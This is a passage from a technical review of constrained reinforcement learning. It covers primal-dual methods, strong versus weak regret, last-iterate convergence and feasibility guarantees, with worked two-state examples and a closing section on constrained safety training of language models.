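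The same paper warns that its average is over policies, not their parameters. Averaging parameters can fail even in the two-state example. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With θ = −10 for "always right" and θ = 10 for "always left", the weighted average is θ ≈ 3.3, which gives p ≈ 0.97 and V₀ ≈ 0.28. If training had pushed "always right" to θ = −30, its behavior would be practically the same, but the average would be θ ≈ −3.3, which gives p ≈ 0.03 and a policy that clearly violates the constraint.

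### The costs of a mixture

A mixture requires the agent to keep every iterate, which for neural networks means storing thousands of sets of weights. In a small problem, the agent can keep fewer policies, since m + 1 deterministic ones are enough, but finding them and their mixing probabilities is an extra task. Averaging occupancy measures avoids the storage but requires estimating how often each iterate visits each state.

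The constraint also holds only on average over the draw. In the two-state example, the agent draws "always right", which has V₁ = −0.5, in a third of the episodes. If a manufacturer instead draws one policy for each robot it sells and never redraws, a third of the robots will violate the constraint for as long as they operate. The stationary policy p = 2/3 has V₁ = 0 on every robot.

### Removing the remaining violation

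After finitely many iterations, the average policy may still violate the constraint slightly. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) removes this violation by raising each threshold by a margin κ. A policy that misses the raised threshold by at most κ still meets the original one.

The price is easy to bound, because the perturbation function P(ξ) is concave. Suppose some policy exceeds all thresholds by φ, and scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1. Between 0 and φ, the graph of P lies on or above its chord, so

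P(0) − P(κ) ≤ (κ/φ)(P(0) − P(φ)) ≤ κ/φ.

The margin only has to match the algorithm's error, which is of order 1/√T, so tightening the constraint doesn't change the convergence rate. Bai and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to find a policy that is within ε of optimal and doesn't violate the constraints, whereas the best earlier method needed on the order of 1/ε⁵.

In the two-state example, a margin of κ = 0.01 is enough for the run of 1,000 iterations with η = 0.12. The run now uses "always right" 331 times, and the averages are V₁ = 0.00175 and V₀ = 0.49825.

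Their algorithm works on a table of occupancy measures, averages the tables over all iterations, and computes one stationary policy from the average. It also enforces the flow constraints through multipliers, so the averaged table satisfies them only approximately, and the margin has to cover this error as well. They tested it on a queue with room for five customers. Averaged over 200 runs, the constraint values stayed above zero with the margin, and the reward was similar with and without it. The theorem guarantees zero violation only in expectation over the randomness of training, so an individual run may still produce a policy that violates the constraint.

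With several constraints and estimated transitions, strict feasibility can require many more samples. It increases the sample bound of Buckley and colleagues by a factor of order m²/((1 − γ)²ζ²), where ζ measures the available slack.

### When violations cancel

Tightening hardly changes the individual iterates. In the run with the margin, 331 of the 1,000 policies still have V₁ = −0.5. These policies are harmless if the agent trains in a simulator. If it learns in the real world, each iterate controls a real episode, and slack in one episode can cancel a violation in another when the two are averaged.

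Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives overly safely in the next. They distinguish two ways of adding up errors over K episodes. Weak regret adds up the differences P* − V₀(πₖ) and c₁ − V₁(πₖ) with their signs. Strong regret counts only the positive ones:

Σₖ max(0, P* − V₀(πₖ)) and Σₖ max(0, c₁ − V₁(πₖ)).

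For the original run on the two-state example, without the margin, the totals after 1,000 episodes are very different:

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shortfall | −8.75 | 163.75 |
| Constraint violation | 8.75 | 172.5 |

The weak totals stay bounded, while both strong totals keep growing by 1/6 per episode on average.

The appropriate measure depends on the constraint. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), which uses the terms "soft" and "hard" violation, describes the soft measure as standard for budgets and long-run averages. With a monthly energy budget, for example, low use on one day can offset high use on another.

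Müller and colleagues credit Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta with raising the problem in 2020. The 2020 work gave an algorithm with strong regret of order √K, but that algorithm solves a linear program over occupancy measures in every episode. For primal-dual methods, which need less computation, it bounded only weak regret. Müller and colleagues added regularization terms that damp the oscillation and proved the first sublinear strong-regret bound for an efficient primal-dual method. Their bound is of order K^0.93, so reducing the guaranteed average strong violation by a factor of ten takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes.

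In practice their method does better than this. They tested it on random CMDPs with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, making the constraint conflict with the reward because otherwise nearly any good policy would satisfy it. The standard primal-dual method kept oscillating and violating the constraint, and a larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but did not change their size. The standard method had lower weak regret, but the regularized method settled down. To see this benefit in a reasonable number of episodes, they had to tune the step size and regularization strength experimentally instead of using the theorem's values.

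### Strong regret of order √T

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) achieves strong regret and violation of order √T over T episodes without regularization. In each episode, its algorithm sets the multiplier to 0 if the current policy appears to satisfy the constraint and to a large value M if it does not, rather than adjusting it in small steps.

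To see why this prevents cancellation, let v(π) be the violation of a policy π. Its reward is at most P* + λ*v(π), so with M > λ*,

V₀(π) − M v(π) ≤ P* − (M − λ*) v(π).

The penalized return on the left is therefore never above P*, so shortfalls are never negative and cannot cancel. If the total shortfall grows like √T, the strong reward regret and the strong violation do too. This corresponds to the max-min form of the problem, in which the multiplier is chosen in response to the policy. In the two-state example with M = 8, the penalized return increases until p = 2/3 and decreases afterwards, so the optimal policy is its unique maximizer.

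The combined reward now jumps whenever the policy crosses the threshold. Stradi and colleagues therefore update the policy with an existing algorithm designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. The agent must also estimate rewards, costs and transitions as it learns, and it sets the multiplier to M only if the constraint fails even under an optimistic estimate. Computing M requires knowing the largest slack ρ that any policy can achieve, because M is (H + 1)/ρ for episodes of H steps.

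Neither method avoids all violations during training. As Müller and colleagues point out, an agent that knows nothing about an environment can't tell that an action is unsafe without trying it. A bound of order √T on the strong violation means the number of episodes that violate the constraint by ε or more is at most of order √T/ε. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) combines regularization with safety margins that shrink during training to keep the total strong violation nearly constant.

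Low strong regret also helps recover a policy after training. If both totals are of order √T, a randomly chosen iterate has an expected reward shortfall and violation of order 1/√T, so the agent no longer needs a mixture. With one constraint, at least half of the iterates have a shortfall and a violation at most four times the respective averages. The bound doesn't identify these iterates, and the last iterate may not be among them.

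## Can the last policy of the training run be made optimal and feasible?

A training run can end with a single policy that is feasible and close to optimal, but not with the standard updates, which keep the policy and the multipliers circling the solution. Researchers have stopped the circling by adding regularization terms, extrapolating from earlier gradients, or adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. A method has last-iterate convergence if its final policy approaches the optimum as training continues.

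Averaging over training runs can hide the policy's oscillation. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated walker under a height limit. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the agent switched between walking normally and lying on the ground.

### An entropy bonus makes the maximizer unique

As explained earlier, an entropy bonus of weight τ breaks the ties between policies and removes the kink from the dual function. In the two-state example, the agent then goes right with probability

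P(RIGHT in L) = σ((1 − λ)/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and the maximizer is the optimal policy p = 2/3 when the multiplier is λ_τ = 1 + τ ln 2.

An algorithm can find λ_τ by gradient descent on the smooth dual function

d_τ(λ) = 0.25(1 + λ) + 0.75τ ln(1 + e^((1 − λ)/τ)).

Starting from λ = 0 with τ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.06, dual descent has essentially reached λ_τ after 35 updates. The policy then stays at p ≈ 0.667 instead of switching back and forth.

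Near the minimum, V₁ changes by 1/(6τ) per unit of λ, so each update with step size η multiplies the error in λ by about 1 − η/(6τ). The error shrinks only if η < 12τ.

### What the bonus costs

The same steepness makes the final policy sensitive to small errors in the multiplier. With τ = 0.01 and a multiplier that is too low by 0.01, the agent goes right with probability σ(1 − ln 2) ≈ 0.58 instead of 1/3, which violates the constraint by about 0.18. The problem gets worse as τ shrinks:

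| τ | λ_τ | Violation if λ is 0.01 too low | Reward lost if λ is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0693 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.0069 | 0.182 | 0.133 |
| 0.001 | 1.0007 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The dual value can be very close to its minimum while the policy still violates the constraints substantially. In the case with the violation of 0.18, it is only 0.0009 above its minimum. Lu and colleagues prove that if the dual value is within Δ of its minimum, the maximizer violates the constraints by at most the order of √(Δ/τ). With τ of order ε, the dual error must therefore be of order ε³ for this bound to guarantee a violation of order ε.

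A large τ avoids this sensitivity but biases the solution. Let π_τ maximize V₀ + τH among the feasible policies, where H is the discounted sum of the policy's entropies. Since π_τ does at least as well on this objective as an optimal policy π*, and entropy is never negative,

V₀(π_τ) + τH(π_τ) ≥ V₀(π*) + τH(π*) ≥ P*.

With A actions, the entropy is at most ln A per step, so H is at most ln A/(1 − γ), and π_τ loses at most τ ln A/(1 − γ) of the main return. For γ = 0.99 and four actions, this bound is about 139τ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, and τ must be at most about 0.007 for the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1. The two-state example has no such bias because the constraint alone determines p.

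### Regularizing the multipliers too

Many methods also add (μ/2) Σᵢ λᵢ² to the dual function. The dual is then strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as a parabola, and gradient descent approaches the minimum at a geometric rate. But the minimum moves. With one constraint and a positive multiplier, the derivative is zero where

V₁ − c₁ + μλ = 0,

so the policy at the minimum misses the threshold by exactly μλ. In the two-state example with μ = τ = 0.01, this is a violation of about 0.01.

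Regularizing both sides also helps methods that update the policy and the multiplier together, without solving an MDP in between. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, propose such a method, called RPG-PD, which uses the same τ for both terms. Apart from a technical restriction on the policy, its updates are

πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) · exp(ηQₖ(s, a)),

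λₖ₊₁ = (1 − ητ)λₖ − η(V₁(πₖ) − c₁),

with λ kept between zero and an upper limit. Qₖ is the value of an action under the combined reward plus a bonus of −τ ln πₖ(a | s) for each action taken.

In the two-state example, the policy update takes a simple form in terms of the log-odds of LEFT, x = ln(p/(1 − p)):

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ητ)xₖ + η(λₖ − 1).

So each update shrinks both x and λ by the factor 1 − ητ before moving them, which works like friction. Near the solution, and in suitably scaled coordinates, one round of updates multiplies the squared distance from it by about

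(1 − ητ)² + η²/6.

When τ = 0, this is greater than 1, so the iterates slowly spiral outward at any step size. When τ > 0, they spiral inward as long as η is below about 12τ.

Ding and colleagues prove that in a general CMDP with one constraint, a measure of squared distance to the regularized solution shrinks by a factor of e^(−ητ) per iteration, down to a remainder of order η/τ. To get a policy within ε of optimal in both reward and violation, they choose η of order ε⁴ and τ of order ε². The bound on the number of iterations is then of order 1/ε⁶, up to logarithms, so it grows a millionfold when ε falls by a factor of ten. They also show that raising the threshold slightly can make the last policy fully feasible.

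Even with the bonus, the Lagrangian is not concave in the policy, so the proof cannot rely on that property. Müller and colleagues explain that regularization makes the Lagrangian strictly concave in the occupancy measure, which is enough for a unique solution. They extend the result to several constraints in episodes of fixed length. They also drop RPG-PD's requirement that every action's probability stay above a minimum, because enforcing it requires solving a small convex program at each iteration.

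### Optimistic gradient steps

Regularization stops the spiral by changing the problem. Optimistic methods keep the original problem but, in each gradient step, replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This amounts to assuming that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time.

Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with the function xy, which x minimizes and y maximizes. The solution is x = y = 0. Ordinary steps of size η are

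xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηyₖ and yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ηxₖ.

Each ordinary step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², because the step is perpendicular to the direction of the solution. In the long run, each optimistic step multiplies x² + y² by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2, or about 1 − η². For η = 0.1, a thousand ordinary steps increase the distance from the solution about 145-fold, while a thousand optimistic steps reduce it to about 0.6% of its initial value.

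Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier update optimistic is not enough in general, although it would allow the use of any existing reinforcement learning algorithm for the policy. In the xy example, making only one variable's update optimistic roughly cancels the outward drift, so the iterates cycle instead of converging.

When both updates are optimistic, their theorem guarantees last-iterate convergence for the CMDP written in terms of occupancy measures. It gives a convergence rate only under strong monotonicity, a curvature condition that the unregularized Lagrangian doesn't satisfy because it is linear in the occupancy measure and in the multipliers. Müller and colleagues also object that the implicit updates in this version have no efficient implementation. Each update must return an occupancy measure that satisfies all the flow constraints of the linear program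 that the method is meant to replace.

Ding and colleagues apply optimism directly to the policy. Their method, OPG-PD, maintains a base policy π̂ and a predicted policy π:

πₖ = Proj(π̂ₖ + ηQₖ₋₁), then π̂ₖ₊₁ = Proj(π̂ₖ + ηQₖ).

Qₖ contains the action values of πₖ under the combined reward at λₖ, and Proj maps to the nearest probability distribution in each state. Like the policy, the multiplier has a base value and a prediction. The base policy therefore moves along a gradient evaluated at the predicted point.

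Results about two-player games don't directly cover this algorithm. Zero-sum games played over many states can be analyzed by treating each state as a separate small game. This doesn't work in a CMDP, because the optimal policy depends on the start distribution, so no policy is best from every state. Ding and colleagues instead measure the distance to a set of optimal policies, weighting each state by how often an optimal policy visits it. They prove that this distance shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically in 1/ε.

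That is much faster than 1/ε⁶, but the theorem has strong conditions. It requires every state to have a positive start probability and all optimal policies to have the same state visitation frequencies. The constant factor is 1/(1 + C), where C depends on the problem and can be extremely small. For γ = 0.9 and four actions, the theorem allows a step size of at most about 0.00006, and C contains the square of this step size, which is at most about 4 · 10⁻⁹.

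Much larger steps can work in practice. Ding and colleagues tested four methods with η = 0.1. Their earlier natural-gradient method, NPG-PD, oscillated and ended with a policy that violated the constraint. RPG-PD's oscillations died out, but regularization slightly lowered its final reward. OPG-PD hardly oscillated and achieved the highest reward. PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier with a feedback rule from control engineering, also avoided oscillation but ended far from optimal.

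### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian is a standard tool in constrained optimization. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, apply it to discounted CMDPs. With one constraint, slack g = V₁(π) − c₁ and a penalty weight β, it is

L_β(π, λ) = V₀(π) + λg − (β/2)g² if g ≤ λ/β,

and V₀(π) + λ²/(2β) if g is larger. In the two-state example, V₀ = 0.5 − V₁, so the first case becomes

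0.5 + (λ − 1)V₁ − (β/2)V₁².

Its maximum is at V₁ = (λ − 1)/β if some policy attains this value. At λ* = 1, where every policy maximizes the ordinary Lagrangian, the only maximizer is now p = 2/3.

In any CMDP without a duality gap, every maximizer of the augmented Lagrangian L_β at λ* is an optimal policy. L_β is never larger than the ordinary Lagrangian, and the two are equal only if the policy is feasible and satisfies complementary slackness. Since the ordinary Lagrangian's maximum at λ* is P*, L_β is at most P* there, and an optimal policy attains this value. Any policy that attains it must be feasible, satisfy complementary slackness and have V₀ = P*. Unlike an entropy bonus, the quadratic term does not bias the solution when the multiplier is exact.

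The multiplier update is

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ − (β/2) min(g, λₖ/β).

In the two-state example, each update halves the distance between λ and λ* = 1. With β = 4 and λ starting at 0, the first maximizer has V₁ = −0.25 and the second has V₁ = −0.125. After ten updates, the violation is below 0.0003.

However, maximizing L_β is no longer an ordinary MDP problem. At each policy, the gradient is that of an MDP with reward r₀ + wr₁, but the weight w = max(λ − βg, 0) depends on the policy. With β = 4 and λ = 1, w is 3 for "always right" and 0 for "always left". This dependence is how the penalty breaks the tie, but it also means that methods based on the Bellman equation, which assume a fixed reward, no longer apply directly.

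Lu and colleagues use projected gradient steps that recompute the weight each time. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² multiplier updates, and the t-th update takes on the order of t² policy steps because the maximization must become more accurate as training goes on. Summed over all the updates, this gives on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy steps. The guarantee also requires every state to have a positive start probability, and it weakens quickly as the smallest such probability falls. They name this as its main limitation in the tabular case. A larger β penalizes violations more strongly but makes each maximization harder to solve accurately.

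### From the final multiplier to a policy

Later in 2026, the same four researchers returned to dual descent with an entropy bonus. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, published in October, Lu and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Starting from the previous policy, take K policy steps on the MDP with the current combined reward and an entropy bonus.
2. Compute the slack of each constraint under the new policy.
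3. Set each multiplier to (1 − ημ)λᵢ − η(Vᵢ − cᵢ) and keep it within a fixed range that contains the optimum.

The algorithm solves the entropy-regularized MDP once more with the final multipliers and returns the resulting policy. Without the entropy bonus, this would be the scalarization fallacy, but with it the maximizer is unique. The algorithm therefore only needs to store the current policy and the multipliers. If μ = 0, it uses the average of the multipliers, which takes almost no memory.

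Each policy step sets

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where Q contains the old policy's action values, including future entropy bonuses. The error in these values shrinks by a factor of about γ per step, so solving an MDP to accuracy ε takes only on the order of ln(1/ε) steps. With this many steps per multiplier update, the bilevel method (so called because one optimization runs inside another) needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy-gradient evaluations if μ = 0. If μ and τ are both of order ε, the number falls to order 1/ε². Up to logarithmic factors, that matches the dependence on ε in the guarantee for averaged iterates.

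Ying, Ding and Lavaei had already obtained the 1/ε² rate for a dual method with an entropy bonus in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2022). However, they used a more complicated accelerated descent and assumed state coverage, meaning that every state has a positive start probability. A robot that always starts in the same position violates this assumption. Lu and colleagues avoid it with a new proof that the dual function is smooth.

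### Removing the inner loop

Solving each MDP accurately wastes computation, since the multipliers and the best policy for them hardly change between updates. Lu and colleagues therefore also analyze K = 1, which uses a single policy step per multiplier update. The policy then lags slightly behind the maximizer for the current multipliers, which causes an error δ in the measured slacks.

In their analysis, an error of size δ can shift the final multiplier by an amount of order δ/μ, and the constraint returns magnify this shift by a factor of order 1/τ, as in the two-state example. If τ and μ are of order ε, keeping the violation at order ε requires δ to be of order ε³. A multiplier update with step size η moves the maximizer's log-probabilities by an amount of order η/τ. If the lag δ is of the same order, η has to be of order ε⁴. The run needs on the order of 1/(ημ) updates, which is of order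 1/ε⁵.

A sharper analysis shows that once the lag is small, each policy step roughly squares it. The error δ is then of order (η/τ)², which allows a larger step size of order ε^2.5 and reduces the total to order 1/ε^3.5. With K policy steps per update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, so K = 2 gives 1/ε^2.75. Squaring reduces the lag only if the lag is below about (1 − γ)/γ, or 0.01 for γ = 0.99, so the method must begin with extra policy steps at the initial multipliers.

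### Comparing the guarantees

The table below uses the comparison in Lu and colleagues' October paper. It is their own assessment of competing methods, including which constants may be unbounded. Two of the methods are new to this report. Gladin and others, in *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2023), regularize only the policy, and Montenegro and others, in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), regularize only the multipliers. All rates are for tabular policies and omit logarithmic factors, except where the rate itself is logarithmic.

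| Method | Gradient evaluations | Constraints | State coverage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and others | 1/ε²; ln(1/ε) for one constraint | several | yes | bilevel |
| Gladin and others | ln(1/ε) | several | yes | bilevel; only for very small ε |
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | one | yes | restricted action probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, OPG-PD | ln(1/ε) | one | yes | constants may be unbounded |
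| Moskovitz and colleagues | not specified | several | no | – |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | several | no | finite horizon |
| Montenegro and others | 1/ε² | several | yes | constants may be unbounded |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | several | yes | bilevel |
| Lu and colleagues, bilevel | 1/ε² | several | no | – |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | several | no | accurate initial policy |

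One entry is disputed. Ding and colleagues say that RPG-PD does not need an exploratory start distribution, and their theorem assumes only Slater's condition.

The rates also omit large constants. In the October analysis, the multiplier step size can be at most of order τ(1 − γ)³/m. With one constraint, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this is 10⁻⁸. Since slacks are at most 100 in size, a multiplier moves by at most 10⁻⁶ per update and needs at least a million updates to get from zero to λ = 1.

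### Testing the last policy

Lu and colleagues compare their method for K = 1 with NPG-PD on a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions. The first arm gives a reward of 1, and the second gives a constraint reward of 1. The threshold is 0.7, so the best policy chooses the first arm with probability 0.3. As in the two-state example, λ* = 1 and every policy maximizes the ordinary Lagrangian at λ*.

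NPG-PD kept oscillating over 1,000 iterations. The new method, with τ = μ = 0.01, 950 multiplier updates and 50 final policy steps, converged. With these settings, the regularized solution chooses the second arm with probability 0.69 and misses the threshold by about 0.01, although Lu and colleagues describe the result as convergence to zero optimality gap and zero violation.

The bandit shows clearly that the entropy bonus stops the oscillation, but it does not test the effect of removing the inner loop. With a single state, the agent's choice of arm does not affect the future, so one policy step already gives the exact maximizer and there is no lag.

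Two small tabular environments, a cliff walk with 21 states and a treasure hunt with 25, are a better test because actions in them affect later states. Lu and colleagues tuned each method by choosing the setting with the smallest optimality gap among those that ended with a constraint violation of at most 0.001. Their method converged without oscillation and faster than RPG-PD, ReLOAD, the augmented Lagrangian, and the methods of Müller and colleagues and Ying and colleagues. On the treasure hunt, even the smallest multiplier step size they tried was about 500 times the limit in their analysis, so the proven rates don't explain this performance.

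## Does recovery still work when the policy is a neural network?

Recovery can still work if the problem that the network approximates has a unique, stable solution at the optimal multiplier. If the network is rich enough, any Lagrangian maximizer that training finds will then be close to that solution. Supervised learning with a strongly convex loss has this property, and so does training a language model with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. An ordinary CMDP usually lacks it. The bound on the duality gap for parameterized policies doesn't determine whether recovery works, because it concerns only the optimal value.

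### A feasibility bound for supervised learning

The main result comes from *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024). The result is for supervised learning, where a model f predicts labels from inputs and there are no states or transitions. The task is to minimize a main loss ℓ₀(f) subject to ℓᵢ(f) ≤ 0 for each constraint i. In the paper's example, a network predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the constraints limit how much its prediction may change when only the recorded race or gender changes.

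These losses are convex in the predictions but not in the network's parameters. Elenter and colleagues therefore compare the network's problem with an ideal problem over a convex set of functions. They assume that:

- the main loss is strongly convex, and changing f by a distance x changes each loss by at most Mx;
- for every function in the ideal set, some parameter setting of the network comes within a distance ν of it;
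- between the two problems' optimal multipliers, the slope of the ideal dual function changes at a rate of at least μ_g and at most β_g;
- some function has more slack in every constraint than any Lagrangian minimizer, which is stronger than Slater's condition.

The third assumption follows from the others if the losses are smooth and the constraints' gradients at the solution are linearly independent.

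Let λ be an optimal multiplier for the network's dual problem, f_θ any network that minimizes the Lagrangian there, and f* the ideal solution. Then

‖ℓ(f_θ) − ℓ(f*)‖² ≤ 2β_g Δ (1 + √(β_g/μ_g))², where Δ = Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁).

Since f* is feasible, this limits how far f_θ can violate any constraint. The proof starts from the fact that replacing a function with the nearest network changes the Lagrangian by at most Δ, and then adds up two errors:

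1. The multiplier λ is within Δ of optimal for the ideal dual function. Because that function is curved, λ is at most √(2Δ/μ_g) away from the ideal multiplier. The constraint values of the ideal minimizer are the slopes of the dual function, so they shift by at most β_g√(2Δ/μ_g).
2. The network f_θ is within Δ of minimizing the ideal Lagrangian at λ. Because that Lagrangian is strongly convex, f_θ must be close to the ideal minimizer, and their constraint values differ by at most √(2β_gΔ).

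The earlier problem with one continuous action shows how curvature limits the harm from a restricted policy class. An agent picks a between 0 and 1, with r₀ = −a², r₁ = a and a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a crude network can output only 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, so that ν = 0.05. At the optimal multiplier λ = 1, the outputs 0.45 and 0.55 tie, and 0.45 is infeasible. The restriction causes this tie, but it is fairly harmless because both outputs are within 0.05 of the ideal action, 0.5.

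The theorem's bound on the violation is much looser, about 0.89 when M = 2 and β_g = μ_g = 1/2. The bound shrinks with the square root of ν, so halving it requires a ν four times smaller.

For an actual training run, Elenter and colleagues bound the constraint violation at the iterate with the best dual value, which may not be the last one. The step size and the error in minimizing the Lagrangian then add to Δ.

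Their experiment does test the last iterate. They trained a two-layer network on the COMPAS dataset of criminal records and compared the final network with a randomized predictor, which draws one of the stored networks for each prediction. The two had similar accuracy and constraint violations. The violations fell by up to a factor of ten as the model class became richer. However, they made the model class less rich by projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions, so the poorer models also had less information about each person.

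A near-feasible solution can still violate constraints. In an illustrative fairness problem, at least one constraint failed in 85% of the iterations after accuracy had settled.

### Which assumptions hold in a CMDP

A CMDP is convex in the occupancy measure, so the comparison with an ideal problem still makes sense. Most of the assumptions about curvature fail, however:

| Assumption | In a finite CMDP |
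|---|---|
| Convex losses with limited sensitivity | Holds, because returns are linear in the occupancy measure |
| Rich parameterization | Can hold, but errors in the action probabilities can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² |
| Strongly convex main loss | Fails, because the main return is linear |
| Curved, smooth dual function | Fails, because the dual function consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks |
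| A policy with more slack than every Lagrangian maximizer | Can fail when policies tie |

The last assumption fails in the two-state example because "always left", the policy with the most slack, is also a maximizer at λ* = 1.

A richer network can't fix this, because the tie between policies that maximize the Lagrangian is already present in the ideal problem. In the two-state example, a table can represent any action probability, so ν = 0 and the theorem would guarantee zero violation if it applied. Yet "always right" still maximizes the Lagrangian and misses the threshold by 0.5.

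An entropy bonus of weight τ adds the missing curvature, but the bound then depends on τ. Near the minimum of the dual function in the two-state example, μ_g and β_g are both about 1/(6τ), so the bound on the violation becomes roughly √(4Δ/(3τ)). If τ is of order ε, guaranteeing a violation of order ε requires Δ to be of order ε³, the same order required of the error in the dual value for tabular policies.

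### Recovery as a separate condition

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, study supervised learning without assuming convex losses. That assumption would exclude many requirements, such as limits on error rates, that are not convex even in the predictions. The paper takes strong duality for a large class of kernel functions from earlier work. It treats feasibility as a further problem, because the dual solution determines only an average of the constraint values of several near-minimizers, and the learner may return any one of them.

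The "closure-realization gap" measures the difficulty. It is the distance between the slopes of the dual function at an optimal multiplier and the constraint values that optimal solutions attain. In the two-state example, the slopes at the kink fill the interval from −0.5 to 0.25, while the optimal policy has a slack of 0. If the dual function is differentiable, the gap is zero and the learned predictor becomes feasible and optimal as the data grow. Otherwise the guarantee leaves a residual error equal to the gap. Unlike ν, the gap is a property of the problem, so a richer model doesn't reduce it.

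Rahimi and colleagues need an extra assumption that strong duality does not imply. This assumption, the Empirical Recovery Condition, concerns how the trained predictors behave as the sample size grows.

Using an augmented Lagrangian also makes the dual function smooth, even when the main loss is not strongly convex. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) note this in *Learning Samples Importance* and use the augmented Lagrangian in their experiments, but their recovery theorem assumes a strongly convex main loss, as does the theorem of Elenter and colleagues. They require a constraint to hold for almost every input instead of on average, and train a second model to supply a multiplier for each input. Their theorem bounds the average violation without letting slack on one input cancel a violation on another.

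The two-state example shows why. With penalty weight β, the augmented dual function near λ* = 1 is

0.5 + (λ − 1)²/(2β),

a parabola in place of the kink. Rahimi and colleagues object that the penalty weight needs tuning and can make the optimization ill-conditioned.

### Last-iterate guarantees in reinforcement learning

The last-iterate guarantees for CMDPs do extend beyond tables, but mostly to log-linear policies, for which

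π(a | s) ∝ exp(θ · φ(s, a)),

where φ(s, a) is a fixed list of features. This covers a neural network only if training changes nothing but its last layer. Lu and colleagues compare how much approximation error each method tolerates if the final policy is to be within order ε of optimal. Their comparison includes a 2026 method by Mondal and Aggarwal for more general policies.

| Method | Policies | Constraints | Tolerated approximation error | Gradient evaluations |
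|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 | log-linear | several | ε⁴ | 1/ε^3.5 |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | general | one | ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Ding and colleagues | log-linear | one | ε⁸ | 1/ε⁶ |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | log-linear | several | ε¹⁶ | 1/ε⁶ |

For ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, these errors range from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. The exponents may not be fully comparable, though. The methods of Mondal and Aggarwal and of Ding and colleagues both fit action values using the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities. Analyses of such methods usually state a mean squared error, so an ε⁸ there would correspond to a typical error of order ε⁴.

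The ε⁴ in the first row is consistent with the analysis for tabular policies, where the error in the measured slacks had to be of order ε³. An error b in the action values changes the policy's log-probabilities, and hence the slacks, by order b/τ. Since τ is of order ε, b must be of order ε⁴ to keep the slack error at order ε³.

The results for general policies also depend on another strong condition. Mondal and Aggarwal, like Montenegro and others, assume that every change in the parameters has at least a minimum effect on the action probabilities. Lu and colleagues point out that log-linear policies violate this condition. Networks also violate it if their parameters can change continuously without changing the policy, for example by scaling up one layer and scaling down the next.

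### Constrained training of language models

Language models are a more favorable case. In constrained RLHF, the model π receives a prompt x and produces a response y, which counts as a single action. It should maximize a reward for helpfulness while its average safety score stays above a threshold. The objective also subtracts τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref. If π could be any distribution over responses, the Lagrangian would have exactly one maximizer, the Gibbs policy mentioned earlier:

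π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp((r₀(x, y) + Σᵢ λᵢ rᵢ(x, y))/τ).

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to eliminate the policy from the dual problem. This leaves a smooth convex function of the multipliers, which can be estimated from the reference model's responses. The method first finds λ* and then trains the model once with the combined reward. This works in the ideal problem because its maximizer is unique and feasible.

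The trained network can only approximate this ideal policy. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) extends the argument of Elenter and colleagues to this setting and shows that the trained model's constraint values differ from the ideal policy's by order √ν. It also studies a multi-shot variant that retrains the model after each multiplier update, so that the multipliers respond to the trained network's constraint violations.

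A unique maximizer doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with one prompt and two responses. Only the first response earns a reward, and the constraint caps its probability at 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference model. With τ = 0.05, the optimal multiplier is λ* = 1, and the optimal policy gives the first response a probability of 0.3. A small change in the multiplier shifts the policy a lot, since at λ = 0.95 the maximizer gives that response a probability of 0.54.

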